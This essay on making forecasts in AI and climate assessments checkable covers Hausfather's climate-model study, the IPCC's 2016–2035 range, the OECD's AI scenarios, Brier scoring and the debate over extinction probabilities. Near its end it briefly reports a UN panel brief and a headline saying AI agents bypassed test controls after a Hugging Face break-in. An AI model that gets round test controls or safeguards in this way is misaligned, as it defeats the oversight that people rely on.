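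*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, compares 17 projections of warming, published between 1970 and 2001, with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. For ten of the 17, the difference was within the margin of error.

The second test allowed for the conditions. Greenhouse gases, and particles from pollution, change the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it. Climate scientists call this change a forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. For each projection, Hausfather and colleagues calculated

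implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing),

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They then did the same with the observed figures. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a forcing of 1.5, and the world then warmed by 0.6°C from a forcing of 1.0. The projected temperature rise was 50% too high, but both calculations give 2.2°C, so the model had the right relationship between forcing and warming. On this test 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

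| | Consistent after the correction | Inconsistent after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent on temperature alone** | 9 | 1 |
| **Inconsistent on temperature alone** | 5 | 2 |

The best-known of the five projections that improved is Scenario B from a 1988 study by James Hansen and colleagues, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. It projected about 54% more warming than occurred. It assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, mainly because it overestimated methane and a group of industrial gases. Correcting for this by dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of roughly 21%, within the margin of error.

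The one projection that lost was J. Murray Mitchell's, from 1970. Its temperature forecast was very close because two errors cancelled out. Mitchell's model ignored the time oceans take to warm, so it produced too much warming per unit of forcing. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so its forcing was too low. Judged only by the temperature it predicted for a given date, it would count as one of the best forecasts in the set.

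The correction has limits. According to RealClimate, there is no obvious way to make it, partly because scientists are still unsure how large the actual forcings were, especially from particles. Hansen's Scenario C came from the same model as Scenario B but failed both tests, because it assumed that forcing would barely change after 2000, and the method doesn't work well in such a case. More projections passed after the correction, but the projections' average skill score was 0.69 on both tests, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

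A government that used Scenario B to decide how much warming to prepare for would have prepared for too much, but the second test shows that the scientists understood the climate better than the first test suggested. An assessment needs both results, because officials want to know what will happen and whether to trust the method next time.

### When a condition becomes an excuse

The second test was possible only because the scientists had stated their conditions in advance and in numbers. Hausfather and colleagues left out any early study that didn't publish its assumed levels of carbon dioxide. Nobody could run such a test on a forecast made "barring unforeseen developments", because the forecasters could decide afterwards which developments had been unforeseen.

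A condition also has to be separate from the result, or the projection can't fail. In climate projections, forcing is the input and temperature is the output, so the forcing can turn out as assumed while the temperature does not. "If current trends continue, AI will complete software tasks of several days by 2030" is different, because the trend is the growth in the length of those tasks, and the result follows from it by arithmetic. If AI couldn't complete such tasks by 2030, that would only mean the trend hadn't continued.

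AI forecasters could instead make a forecast conditional on an input, such as computing power. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), reports that the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. An assessment could state what it expects AI to do by 2029 if that growth continues. The forecast would be wrong if the growth continued and AI stopped improving, but it would no longer apply if the growth stopped. This wouldn't be as clean as the climate case, because AI progress could speed up or slow down for reasons that the condition doesn't cover. By one estimate the paper cites, better algorithms account for 5 to 40% of past gains.

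Authors should also say how likely the condition is. The guidance note recommends stating this separately, because a finding can be nearly certain given its condition even if the condition is doubtful. Suppose there is a 60% chance that computing power keeps growing, a 70% chance of some capability by 2029 if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. A ministry needs the 50%, and a report that gave only the 70% would mislead it even though that figure is correct.

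### A range for 2016–2035

Six years after the glacier claim, the IPCC published another prediction with an end date of 2035. In *Near-term Climate Change*, Kirtman, Power and colleagues (2013) wrote, with medium confidence, that the average global temperature for 2016–2035 would "likely" be 0.3 to 0.7°C above the 1986–2005 average.

The prediction has nearly all the parts of a complete claim. It specifies a quantity that several agencies measure, a period, a range and a defined likelihood of at least 66%. It has only two conditions, that there is no major volcanic eruption and no lasting change in the sun's output. Kirtman and colleagues also estimate the effect of an eruption, which makes it hard to blame a large error on a small one. An eruption like Pinatubo's in 1991 would cool the world by several tenths of a degree the next year, and the effect would fade over the following few years.

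The IPCC's near-term temperature prediction didn't need a condition about emissions, because emissions make little difference over so short a period. By 2030 the results for the IPCC's four emission paths differ by at most 0.2°C, while the models differ from each other by about 0.4°C. Ed Hawkins, a contributing author, was glad that people could soon check the prediction. When a reader of Climate Lab Book's *Near-term global surface temperature projections in IPCC AR5* asked why the range seemed low compared with the models, he replied that the range was expert judgment, based on several kinds of evidence.

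More than half of the period has now passed. According to Hawkins's post, 1986–2005 was 0.61°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, so the predicted range is about 0.9 to 1.3°C above that older average. Temperatures in the decade to 2024 averaged about 1.2°C above it, so the prediction is holding so far, but in the upper half of its range. The remaining years will probably be warmer, so the final average could be near the top of the range or above it. "Likely" allows up to a one in three chance of a result outside the range.

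The IPCC called it very unlikely that the 20-year average would exceed 1.5°C. Warming in 2024 alone did exceed 1.5°C, and a critic could cite that year as proof that the prediction was wrong. The IPCC can answer that it was predicting a 20-year average, because it said so at the time.

### Four scenarios for 2030

The OECD chose to describe four scenarios for AI in 2030 rather than make a forecast. Hobbs and colleagues based the scenarios on evidence up to October 2025.

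| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Assumed growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | One more doubling, then none |
| Progress slows | Well-scoped tasks that take people hours or days | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Doubling every seven months |
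| Progress accelerates | Cognitive tasks as well as people or better | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |

The paper gives no probabilities. It calls all four scenarios plausible and adds that they don't cover every possibility, so even a result outside all four wouldn't contradict it. In the executive summary of the International AI Safety Report, which drew on the OECD's work, Bengio and colleagues similarly write that progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, a range that covers nearly every outcome.

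The growth assumptions in the last column, by contrast, contain numbers. Hobbs and colleagues put the 80% time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 26 minutes. They projected that the horizon would reach three hours in about September 2027 if progress slowed, March 2027 if it continued and early 2027 if it accelerated. If progress stalled, the horizon would stop at 52 minutes. Todd, relying on METR's newer tasks, reports that it reached three hours in April 2026, well ahead of even the fastest scenario. The stalled scenario already looked wrong within six months of the paper's evidence cut-off.

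Hobbs and colleagues call these figures illustrative and describe the 10% in the fastest scenario as relatively arbitrary. They note that the same level of capability would arrive in 2027 if the figure were 30%, and in 2034 if it were 3%.

Units also need care. The paper's chart of the scenarios stops at 43,830 minutes, labeled as roughly one month. That is a calendar month, including nights and weekends, but time horizons count working time, so the 730 hours amount to about 18 working weeks. The paper's text also gives GPT-5's 50% horizon as 217 minutes, but its table has 137. Since 137 minutes is 2 hours 17 minutes, somebody probably misread "2:17" as 217.

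Scenarios without probabilities can still help policymakers test a plan. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, presents its scenarios as tools for stress-testing policy and says they are not predictions. A ministry can adopt a measure that is cheap and useful in every scenario, such as a duty to report serious AI incidents, without knowing which future is coming.

Scenarios help much less when a measure pays off in only one of them. Suppose a safeguard costs €10 million and prevents a loss of €200 million, but only if progress accelerates. It is worth buying if that scenario is more than 5% likely. If the report describes four scenarios without giving their probabilities, officials will have to guess, perhaps by giving each one 25% or by choosing one from the middle.

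There is a reasonable argument for leaving probabilities out. According to Understanding Uncertainty, a statistics website, the IPCC gave none for its emission scenarios. Emissions depend partly on what governments decide, so giving probabilities would have meant predicting the readers' own decisions. The argument also suits the World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026), whose four scenarios depend partly on how well prepared workers are, which governments can change. But it applies less well to whether AI research runs into technical limits, which a ministry largely can't control.

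The OECD had some of the information it needed to give each of its four scenarios a probability. It interviewed nine technical experts, whose expectations for performance in 2030 matched the two middle scenarios. It could have asked each expert for the four probabilities and published the spread. The experts had little confidence in their predictions, but a wide spread would have conveyed that.

### Three sentences, rewritten

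The following rewrites show how the parts of a claim work together. The probabilities are invented.

**Capability.** Take the sentence "AI could soon carry out long software projects." Its event needs a test, so "long software projects" becomes an 80% time horizon of 40 hours on METR's tasks. "Soon" becomes a set of dates and "could" a set of probabilities. Adding the conditions, the source and the grounds for revision gives:

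> There is a 10% chance that a publicly available AI system will reach an 80% time horizon of 40 hours by June 2027, a 50% chance by June 2028 and a 90% chance by the end of 2030. We will judge this forecast by METR's published measurements, and it lapses if METR stops publishing them. We extrapolated from METR's figures, assuming doubling times of 3.6 to 7 months, and will revise the forecast if a year's measurements show a doubling time outside that range.

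| Wording | Reached in March 2027 | Reached in 2032 | Never reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI could soon carry out long software projects" | True | Arguably true | Nobody can show that it was false |
| "AI will carry out week-long software projects by 2030" | True, but no warning that it might come so early | False | False |
| "If current trends continue, AI will carry out week-long software projects by 2030" | Untested, because the trend sped up | Untested, because the trend slowed | Untested, for the same reason |
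| The full version | The authors gave this at most 10% | The authors gave any date after 2030 10% | Included in the same 10% |

A reader needs the full version to know how surprised to be by the outcome. It also shows officials in advance that the event might come early, which a single date does not.

**Biological uplift.** "AI gives novices substantial help in making biological weapons" mixes a finding with a forecast, so it needs to become two statements. The finding can give the completion rates from the laboratory trial of mid-2025 and say that it was too small to rule out either a large benefit or none. Later models can't make that false, because it names the period. The forecast might read:

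> There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2029 somebody will publish a similar trial of models released in 2026 or later, with at least 200 novices in each group. If so, there is a 35% chance that AI will at least double the completion rate in that trial, with a 95% interval for the ratio entirely above 1.

Suppose AI doubled a completion rate of 6%, which is close to the rate in the 2025 trial. With 200 people in each group, 12 would succeed without AI and 24 with it, and the interval for the ratio would run from 1.03 to 3.9. With much smaller groups and the same rates, the interval would include 1 and the trial would fail the test. The chance that a trial appears and finds a doubling is 60% × 35% = 21%.

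| Wording | A trial finds a doubling in 2027 | A trial first finds it in 2031 | No trial ever finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI gives novices substantial help" | Looks right | Looks premature | Looks false |
| "Testing could not rule out substantial help" | Still true | Still true | Still true |
| The full version | The authors gave this 21% | Missed the deadline, which the authors gave 79% | Also within the 79% |

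In the last case, officials would still need to know whether trials had found a smaller effect or no suitable trial had been run. The full version separates these possibilities by giving a 40% chance that no suitable trial appears. Without that figure, readers could mistake a lack of research for evidence of safety.

**Jobs.** Amodei's warning that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" needs a definition of those jobs that statisticians can use, a starting point for "half" and a clear deadline. A rewrite might be:

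> There is a 20% chance that in at least one quarter before the end of 2030, the share of Americans aged 22 to 25 who work in the 50 occupations listed in the annex will be 30% or more below its level at the end of 2026. This counts losses from every cause. If AI made no further progress, we would put the chance at 8%.

Using a share keeps a fall in the number of young people from being mistaken for a loss of jobs. "In at least one quarter" covers a steep fall in 2028 followed by a recovery, which a forecast for the final quarter of 2030 would miss. Nobody can ever check the 8%, but comparing it with the 20% shows how much of the risk the authors attribute to further progress in AI.

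If the fall came in 2027, Amodei's supporters would say he had been right, and anyone who had published the rewrite would have to admit that they had thought the fall unlikely. If it came in 2033, critics would call Amodei's warning false, and supporters would reply that he had only said "could". The rewrite would have given an 80% chance to what happened, which was no fall by its deadline. If the fall never came, the argument over "could" might go on indefinitely, whereas the figures for late 2030 would show whether the fall in the rewrite had happened in time.

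### Wording for the headline

One objection is that no newspaper will print any of these paragraphs. The InterAcademy Council observed that even the IPCC's own summaries lose important caveats because they have to be short, and journalists then shorten them further.

Authors can word a forecast so that its probability is harder to cut. "AI will halve the number of junior office jobs by 2030, with a probability of 20%" misstates the forecast if an editor removes the last five words. "There is a one in five chance that AI will halve the number of junior office jobs by 2030" is harder to shorten this way, because the probability comes first and is part of the main clause. A condition should likewise come before the result. Authors can also write the one-line summary themselves instead of leaving it to a press office.

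This advice is based on how sentences work, not on experiments with editors, and some editors will still turn a one in five chance into a certainty in the headline. But an official deciding on a budget will usually have the full text, and so will anyone who later checks the forecast. If the wording was vague, the report's writers can't prove to them what they meant.

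## How to keep one failed forecast from discrediting the report

Suppose an assessment makes 20 forecasts and gives each a 90% chance of coming true. If the authors are well calibrated and the forecasts are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and on average two will fail. Better wording can't prevent these misses, but the authors can arrange the report so that a miss does little damage to the rest of it.

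### Forecasts that fail together

AI forecasts rarely fail independently, because most depend on the same guess about how fast AI will improve. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress departs sharply from the assumed trend. If it does, each forecast has a 40% chance of failing, and if it doesn't, each has a 2.5% chance. Each forecast's overall chance of failing is still 10% (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5%), so each is 90% likely to come true.

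| 20 forecasts, each 90% likely | Independent | With this shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of misses | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one miss | 88% | 52% |
| Chance of five or more | 4% | 19% |
| Chance of eight or more | 0.04% | 12% |

If the forecasts share a cause, the report is more likely to contain no wrong forecasts, but also far more likely to contain eight or more.

According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, and 38 of their questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored significantly higher than the participants had expected on three tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. A critic could count three failures, but they probably had a single cause, as most misses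 by the institute's later panel did.

Authors can prepare readers for failed forecasts by grouping forecasts that share an assumption and stating how many they expect to fail. A report might say that about two of its 20 forecasts will probably fail, and that if AI progress speeds up, several of the 12 about software will fail together. Newspapers may report this as experts admitting they will be wrong, but the same explanation would sound like an excuse if it came only after a forecast had failed.

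### Where forecasts go and whose they are

A report should separate its findings from its forecasts and label each. Bengio and colleagues mostly do this in the International AI Safety Report, which has one section on current capabilities and another on capabilities by 2030. But the executive summary's paragraph on jobs mixes the two. It begins with a forecast, that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", and ends with findings about employment so far. A reader who stops believing the forecast may stop believing the findings as well.

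If forecasts have their own chapter, an official who cares about one subject may never read them. The safety report already has this problem, since its jobs section doesn't mention the projection about software tasks. Cross-references help, but they bring the forecasts back into pages meant to be free of them.

It also helps to name whoever made a forecast. Bengio and colleagues attribute the FrontierMath forecast to experts in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The statement that experts gave a 50% chance stays true whatever happens, so a miss counts mainly against those experts. This protects the assessment only partly, because its authors chose which forecast to print, and the IPCC was still blamed for a forecast it attributed to WWF. Attribution can also frustrate officials, who may want to know what the assessment's authors think. If the authors add that they find the number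 reasonable, they share the blame for a miss.

An attribution must also describe the survey question correctly. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a figure of 23% for rapid AI progress by 2030, from its regular survey of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Critics pointed out that the survey had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario matched reality best, not how probable the scenario was. The institute then corrected its wording, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An assessment that had copied the original wording would have attributed a forecast to the panel that it hadn't made.

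The date of the survey matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* repeats a question about AI's effect on society that its panel first answered in the summer of 2025, so "the panel expects" is ambiguous unless the writer says which round.

### What belongs in the summary

Journalists will look first at the summary, so a number that rests on a single source is safest outside it. The safety report's executive summary contains no dated numerical forecast. The official press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), also has none in its highlights, which describe only what had already happened. Journalists who relied on these texts had no forecast date to misquote, though this also left ministers who read nothing else without one for planning.

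People may still notice a claim that is left out of the summary, as the IPCC found. Even a finding can change between the report and the press release. The press release says AI had become able to complete some software tasks that take people "multiple hours", while the report's own list of developments gives "about half an hour". Both are defensible, because the longer time fits a 50% success rate and the shorter one 80%, but neither passage gives the rate.

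Forecasters have the same trouble with their own summaries. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that a blog post about one round of the expert panel left out the nuance in the full report. The question was when AI would beat superforecasters, and Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

The box of key points that opens the safety report's section on 2030 is riskier than the executive summary, because a critic with no knowledge of AI could notice that one of its figures differs from the main text. The box says the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text says it will grow roughly 3,000-fold if it keeps growing fivefold a year. The two figures may count from different starting points, since three years of fivefold growth give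 125 and five years give 3,125.

Somebody would probably have caught the wrong glacier date by tracing it to its first source, an unpublished study that gave no date. For every dated claim, a person who didn't write the passage should open the original document and record the exact question, the date of the answer and any conditions. If each claim takes a day, one researcher will need about a month to check 20 claims, and the evidence will be a month older by then.

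### The deletion test

Before publication, authors can check which conclusions depend on a forecast. They list the claims that support each conclusion, strike out the forecast and everything calculated from it, and ask whether the remaining claims support the conclusion just as strongly.

Suppose a report argued that governments should have inspectors inside AI companies by 2028, because AI may soon speed up AI research. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but their evidence could be used to support this argument. On one test of research engineering, AI agents did better than people at two-hour tasks and worse at eight-hour ones. Each advance that speeds up research might also make the next advance easier. Forecasters gave an 8 to 20% chance that six years' worth of progress would soon happen in two.

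Without that forecast, there is still reason to think inspectors would be useful at some point, but no longer a reason for the deadline. A government could reasonably leave the matter to ordinary legislation.

The report could replace the date with a trigger. Forecasters in the same study raised their estimate to 18% for a world in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The report could recommend having inspectors in place before AI reaches that level. That recommendation would still hold if the date were wrong, though AI might reach that level with too little warning to hire them.

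Bengio and colleagues conclude that policymakers need contingency plans for several possible futures. They base this on gaps in the evidence. Researchers can't reliably predict when a capability will appear, nobody knows how long supplies of data, chips and energy will keep up, and there is little evidence on how far AI can automate its own development. The conclusion still stands without the FrontierMath forecast and the seven-month doubling time. It is a little stronger now that AI has passed the level forecast for 2030 in 2026, because the miss is further evidence that such forecasts are unreliable.

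Forecasts that share a cause can fail together, so anyone checking whether a conclusion holds without them has to remove them as a group. A conclusion might survive the loss of any one of five forecasts about software but not the loss of all five.

Authors need not drop a conclusion because it depends on a forecast, since some of the most urgent conclusions depend on timing. If they kept only the conclusions that would hold without the forecast, they would give ministers only general advice to monitor developments and prepare for many outcomes. They should instead state the forecast in the same sentence as the conclusion, so that readers can see what would no longer hold if the forecast failed.

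### Keeping score

The Brier score measures how close a set of probabilities came to what happened. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), and square the result. The score is the average over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging, because a person who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best average score by saying 70%.

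| Invented forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a named coding test this year | 0.9 | Happened | 0.01 |
| An AI company's revenue passes a stated level | 0.7 | Happened | 0.09 |
| Unemployment among young programmers passes a stated level | 0.8 | Did not happen | 0.64 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.25** |

The two successful forecasts alone would have scored 0.05. Adding one miss makes the authors look hardly better than someone who always says 50%.

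A single miss matters much less in a longer record. If 18 of 20 forecasts made at 90% come true, the Brier score is 0.09, which is what a calibrated forecaster should expect. A third miss would raise it to 0.13. In a record of 200 such forecasts, one extra miss would add only 0.004.

A long record also makes a single miss weaker evidence that the authors are overconfident. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the authors are well calibrated and that they are overconfident, with their 90% forecasts coming true only 70% of the time. If their only forecast fails, the odds become 3 to 1 that they are overconfident, because overconfident authors miss 30% of the time and calibrated ones 10%. If the same miss comes with 19 successes, the odds are 3 × (0.7/0.9)¹⁹ to 1, or about 1 to 40. The successes count for less if they all had the same cause.

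A report's record of its past predictions has to include the failures. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) announces the ninth edition of an investor's annual survey of AI, which makes predictions each year and later grades them. Neither official assessment does as much. But the announcement mentions only three past predictions, all of which came true, and a reader who saw only those would learn nothing about the survey's calibration.

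### How the safety report looks back

The 2026 safety report reviews the 2025 edition in a short passage headed "Updates". Bengio and colleagues write that developments "have largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" in that edition. They mention better scientific reasoning, more capable agents and very large investments in data centres, but don't list or score the earlier edition's forecasts. "Largely" implies that some developments didn't match those trajectories, but readers can't tell which ones.

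The report contains numbers that would have allowed a proper check. According to its list of developments, the length of software tasks AI can reliably complete rose in a year from under 10 minutes to about half an hour. That is at least a threefold increase, and doubling every seven months would give a 3.3-fold increase over the same period.

The next edition could try to score the February 2026 forecasts, but most of them can't be judged good or bad.

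| Forecast in the 2026 edition | Probability | Position in late 2026 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score of 55% by 2027 | 50% | Happened | 0.25 |
| FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030 | 50% | Happened | 0.25 |
| AI uses at least 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030 | 50% (median) | Open | 0.25 either way |
| Six years of AI progress in two, AI forecasting experts | 20% | Open | 0.64 if it happens, 0.04 if not |
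| The same, superforecasters | 8% | Open | 0.85 if it happens, 0.006 if not |
| Software tasks of several days by 2030, if the trend continues | None | The trend sped up | None possible |

A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so an assessment that publishes only median dates can never build a good Brier record. It would also have to publish, for example, the dates by which the experts gave the event a 10% and a 90% chance of happening.

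A forecast with a single deadline also can't show how early an event came. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so in 2026. The forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but a government that had planned around 2040 would have been badly surprised. Additional probabilities for 2027, 2030 and 2035 would have exposed the error.

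### Shorter updates between editions

A claim that is wrong or out of date does more harm the longer it stands uncorrected. The safety report's team therefore introduced shorter documents called Key Updates. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not capture the pace of change. PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) dates the first update, on capabilities and risks, to 15 October 2025. The second, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. Its front matter, in Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), credits an advisory panel from 30 countries with technical feedback, so the shorter format kept some outside review.

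No Key Update appears to have come out in 2026. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources still put the total at two when it revised its page on the second, *Second key update* (2025), in June 2026. The February report's evidence cut-off is now a year old. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, 3.2-fold in six months and 1.8-fold in three. A quarterly update would have kept the published figure within a factor of two of the current one, not counting the time needed for writing and review.

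The updates have so far been separate documents. Someone who downloads the February report today won't find a note beside the sentence calling the automation of long tasks "infeasible". A dated correction in the online text would reach more of the people who need it. But if the report is revised often, critics can present every change as a retreat, as they did when the medians behind *AI 2027* moved.

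The UN panel's briefs serve a similar purpose. The brief on the Hugging Face break-in led to the IBTimes UK headline *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). A short document written soon after an incident is at least as easy to reduce to one alarming word as a long report, and its writers have had less time to check it.

### Whether to leave the numbers out

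The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should disregard any estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, because nobody can justify one. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and records of smaller impacts. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no reliable theory, so forecasters have to guess. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts' upper estimates were at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower ones.

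Scoring forecasts for accuracy doesn't solve this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always states it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the first is better, because saying 1% about something that doesn't happen adds a penalty of only 0.0001. The logarithmic score, another common method, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to choose the high end of their range.

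Their other objection is political. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of AI models, owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and a guess doesn't provide one. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

One reader commented below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary. A policy should help whether the risk is high or low. Calling a risk "negligible" is a judgment of probability, and leaving out the number makes that judgment harder to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a defensible political view but doesn't make the risk smaller.

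As a compromise, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University proposes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that experts give three numbers that add up to 1: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and how much they don't know. For example, suppose a die has one star and two blank sides showing, and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6, and ignorance makes up the other 3/6. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3, but that single figure doesn't show how much is unknown.

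Lohn shows that a 25% risk of extinction could mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. An official should act on the first and fund research on the second. The three numbers are still personal judgments, and when ignorance is as high as in the second case, almost no outcome could show them to be wrong. This format therefore suits risks for which nobody could score a forecast anyway.

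Most forecasts in AI assessments are of milestones, such as test scores and economic effects. Narayanan and Kapoor accept these forecasts because events settle them often enough to show who is good at making them, but they warn that a milestone may be too narrow to matter. For example, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question's definition relied on graduate exams. Both also contributed to the 2026 safety report, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

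By their standard, an assessment can give probabilities for time horizons and for employment in a defined group of occupations. It can also give them for the result of a biological uplift trial, because people can check that result. The chance that AI will help someone cause a pandemic that kills millions is much closer to the extinction case. For that chance, an assessment would do better to print the range of expert estimates, with the reasons behind them, than to average the estimates into one figure.

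An assessment that gives no numbers may also lose influence to people who offer them. An official who finds no figure for job losses in the safety report will probably come across Amodei's, which has no stated method. However, nobody seems to have measured how often officials turn to such sources.
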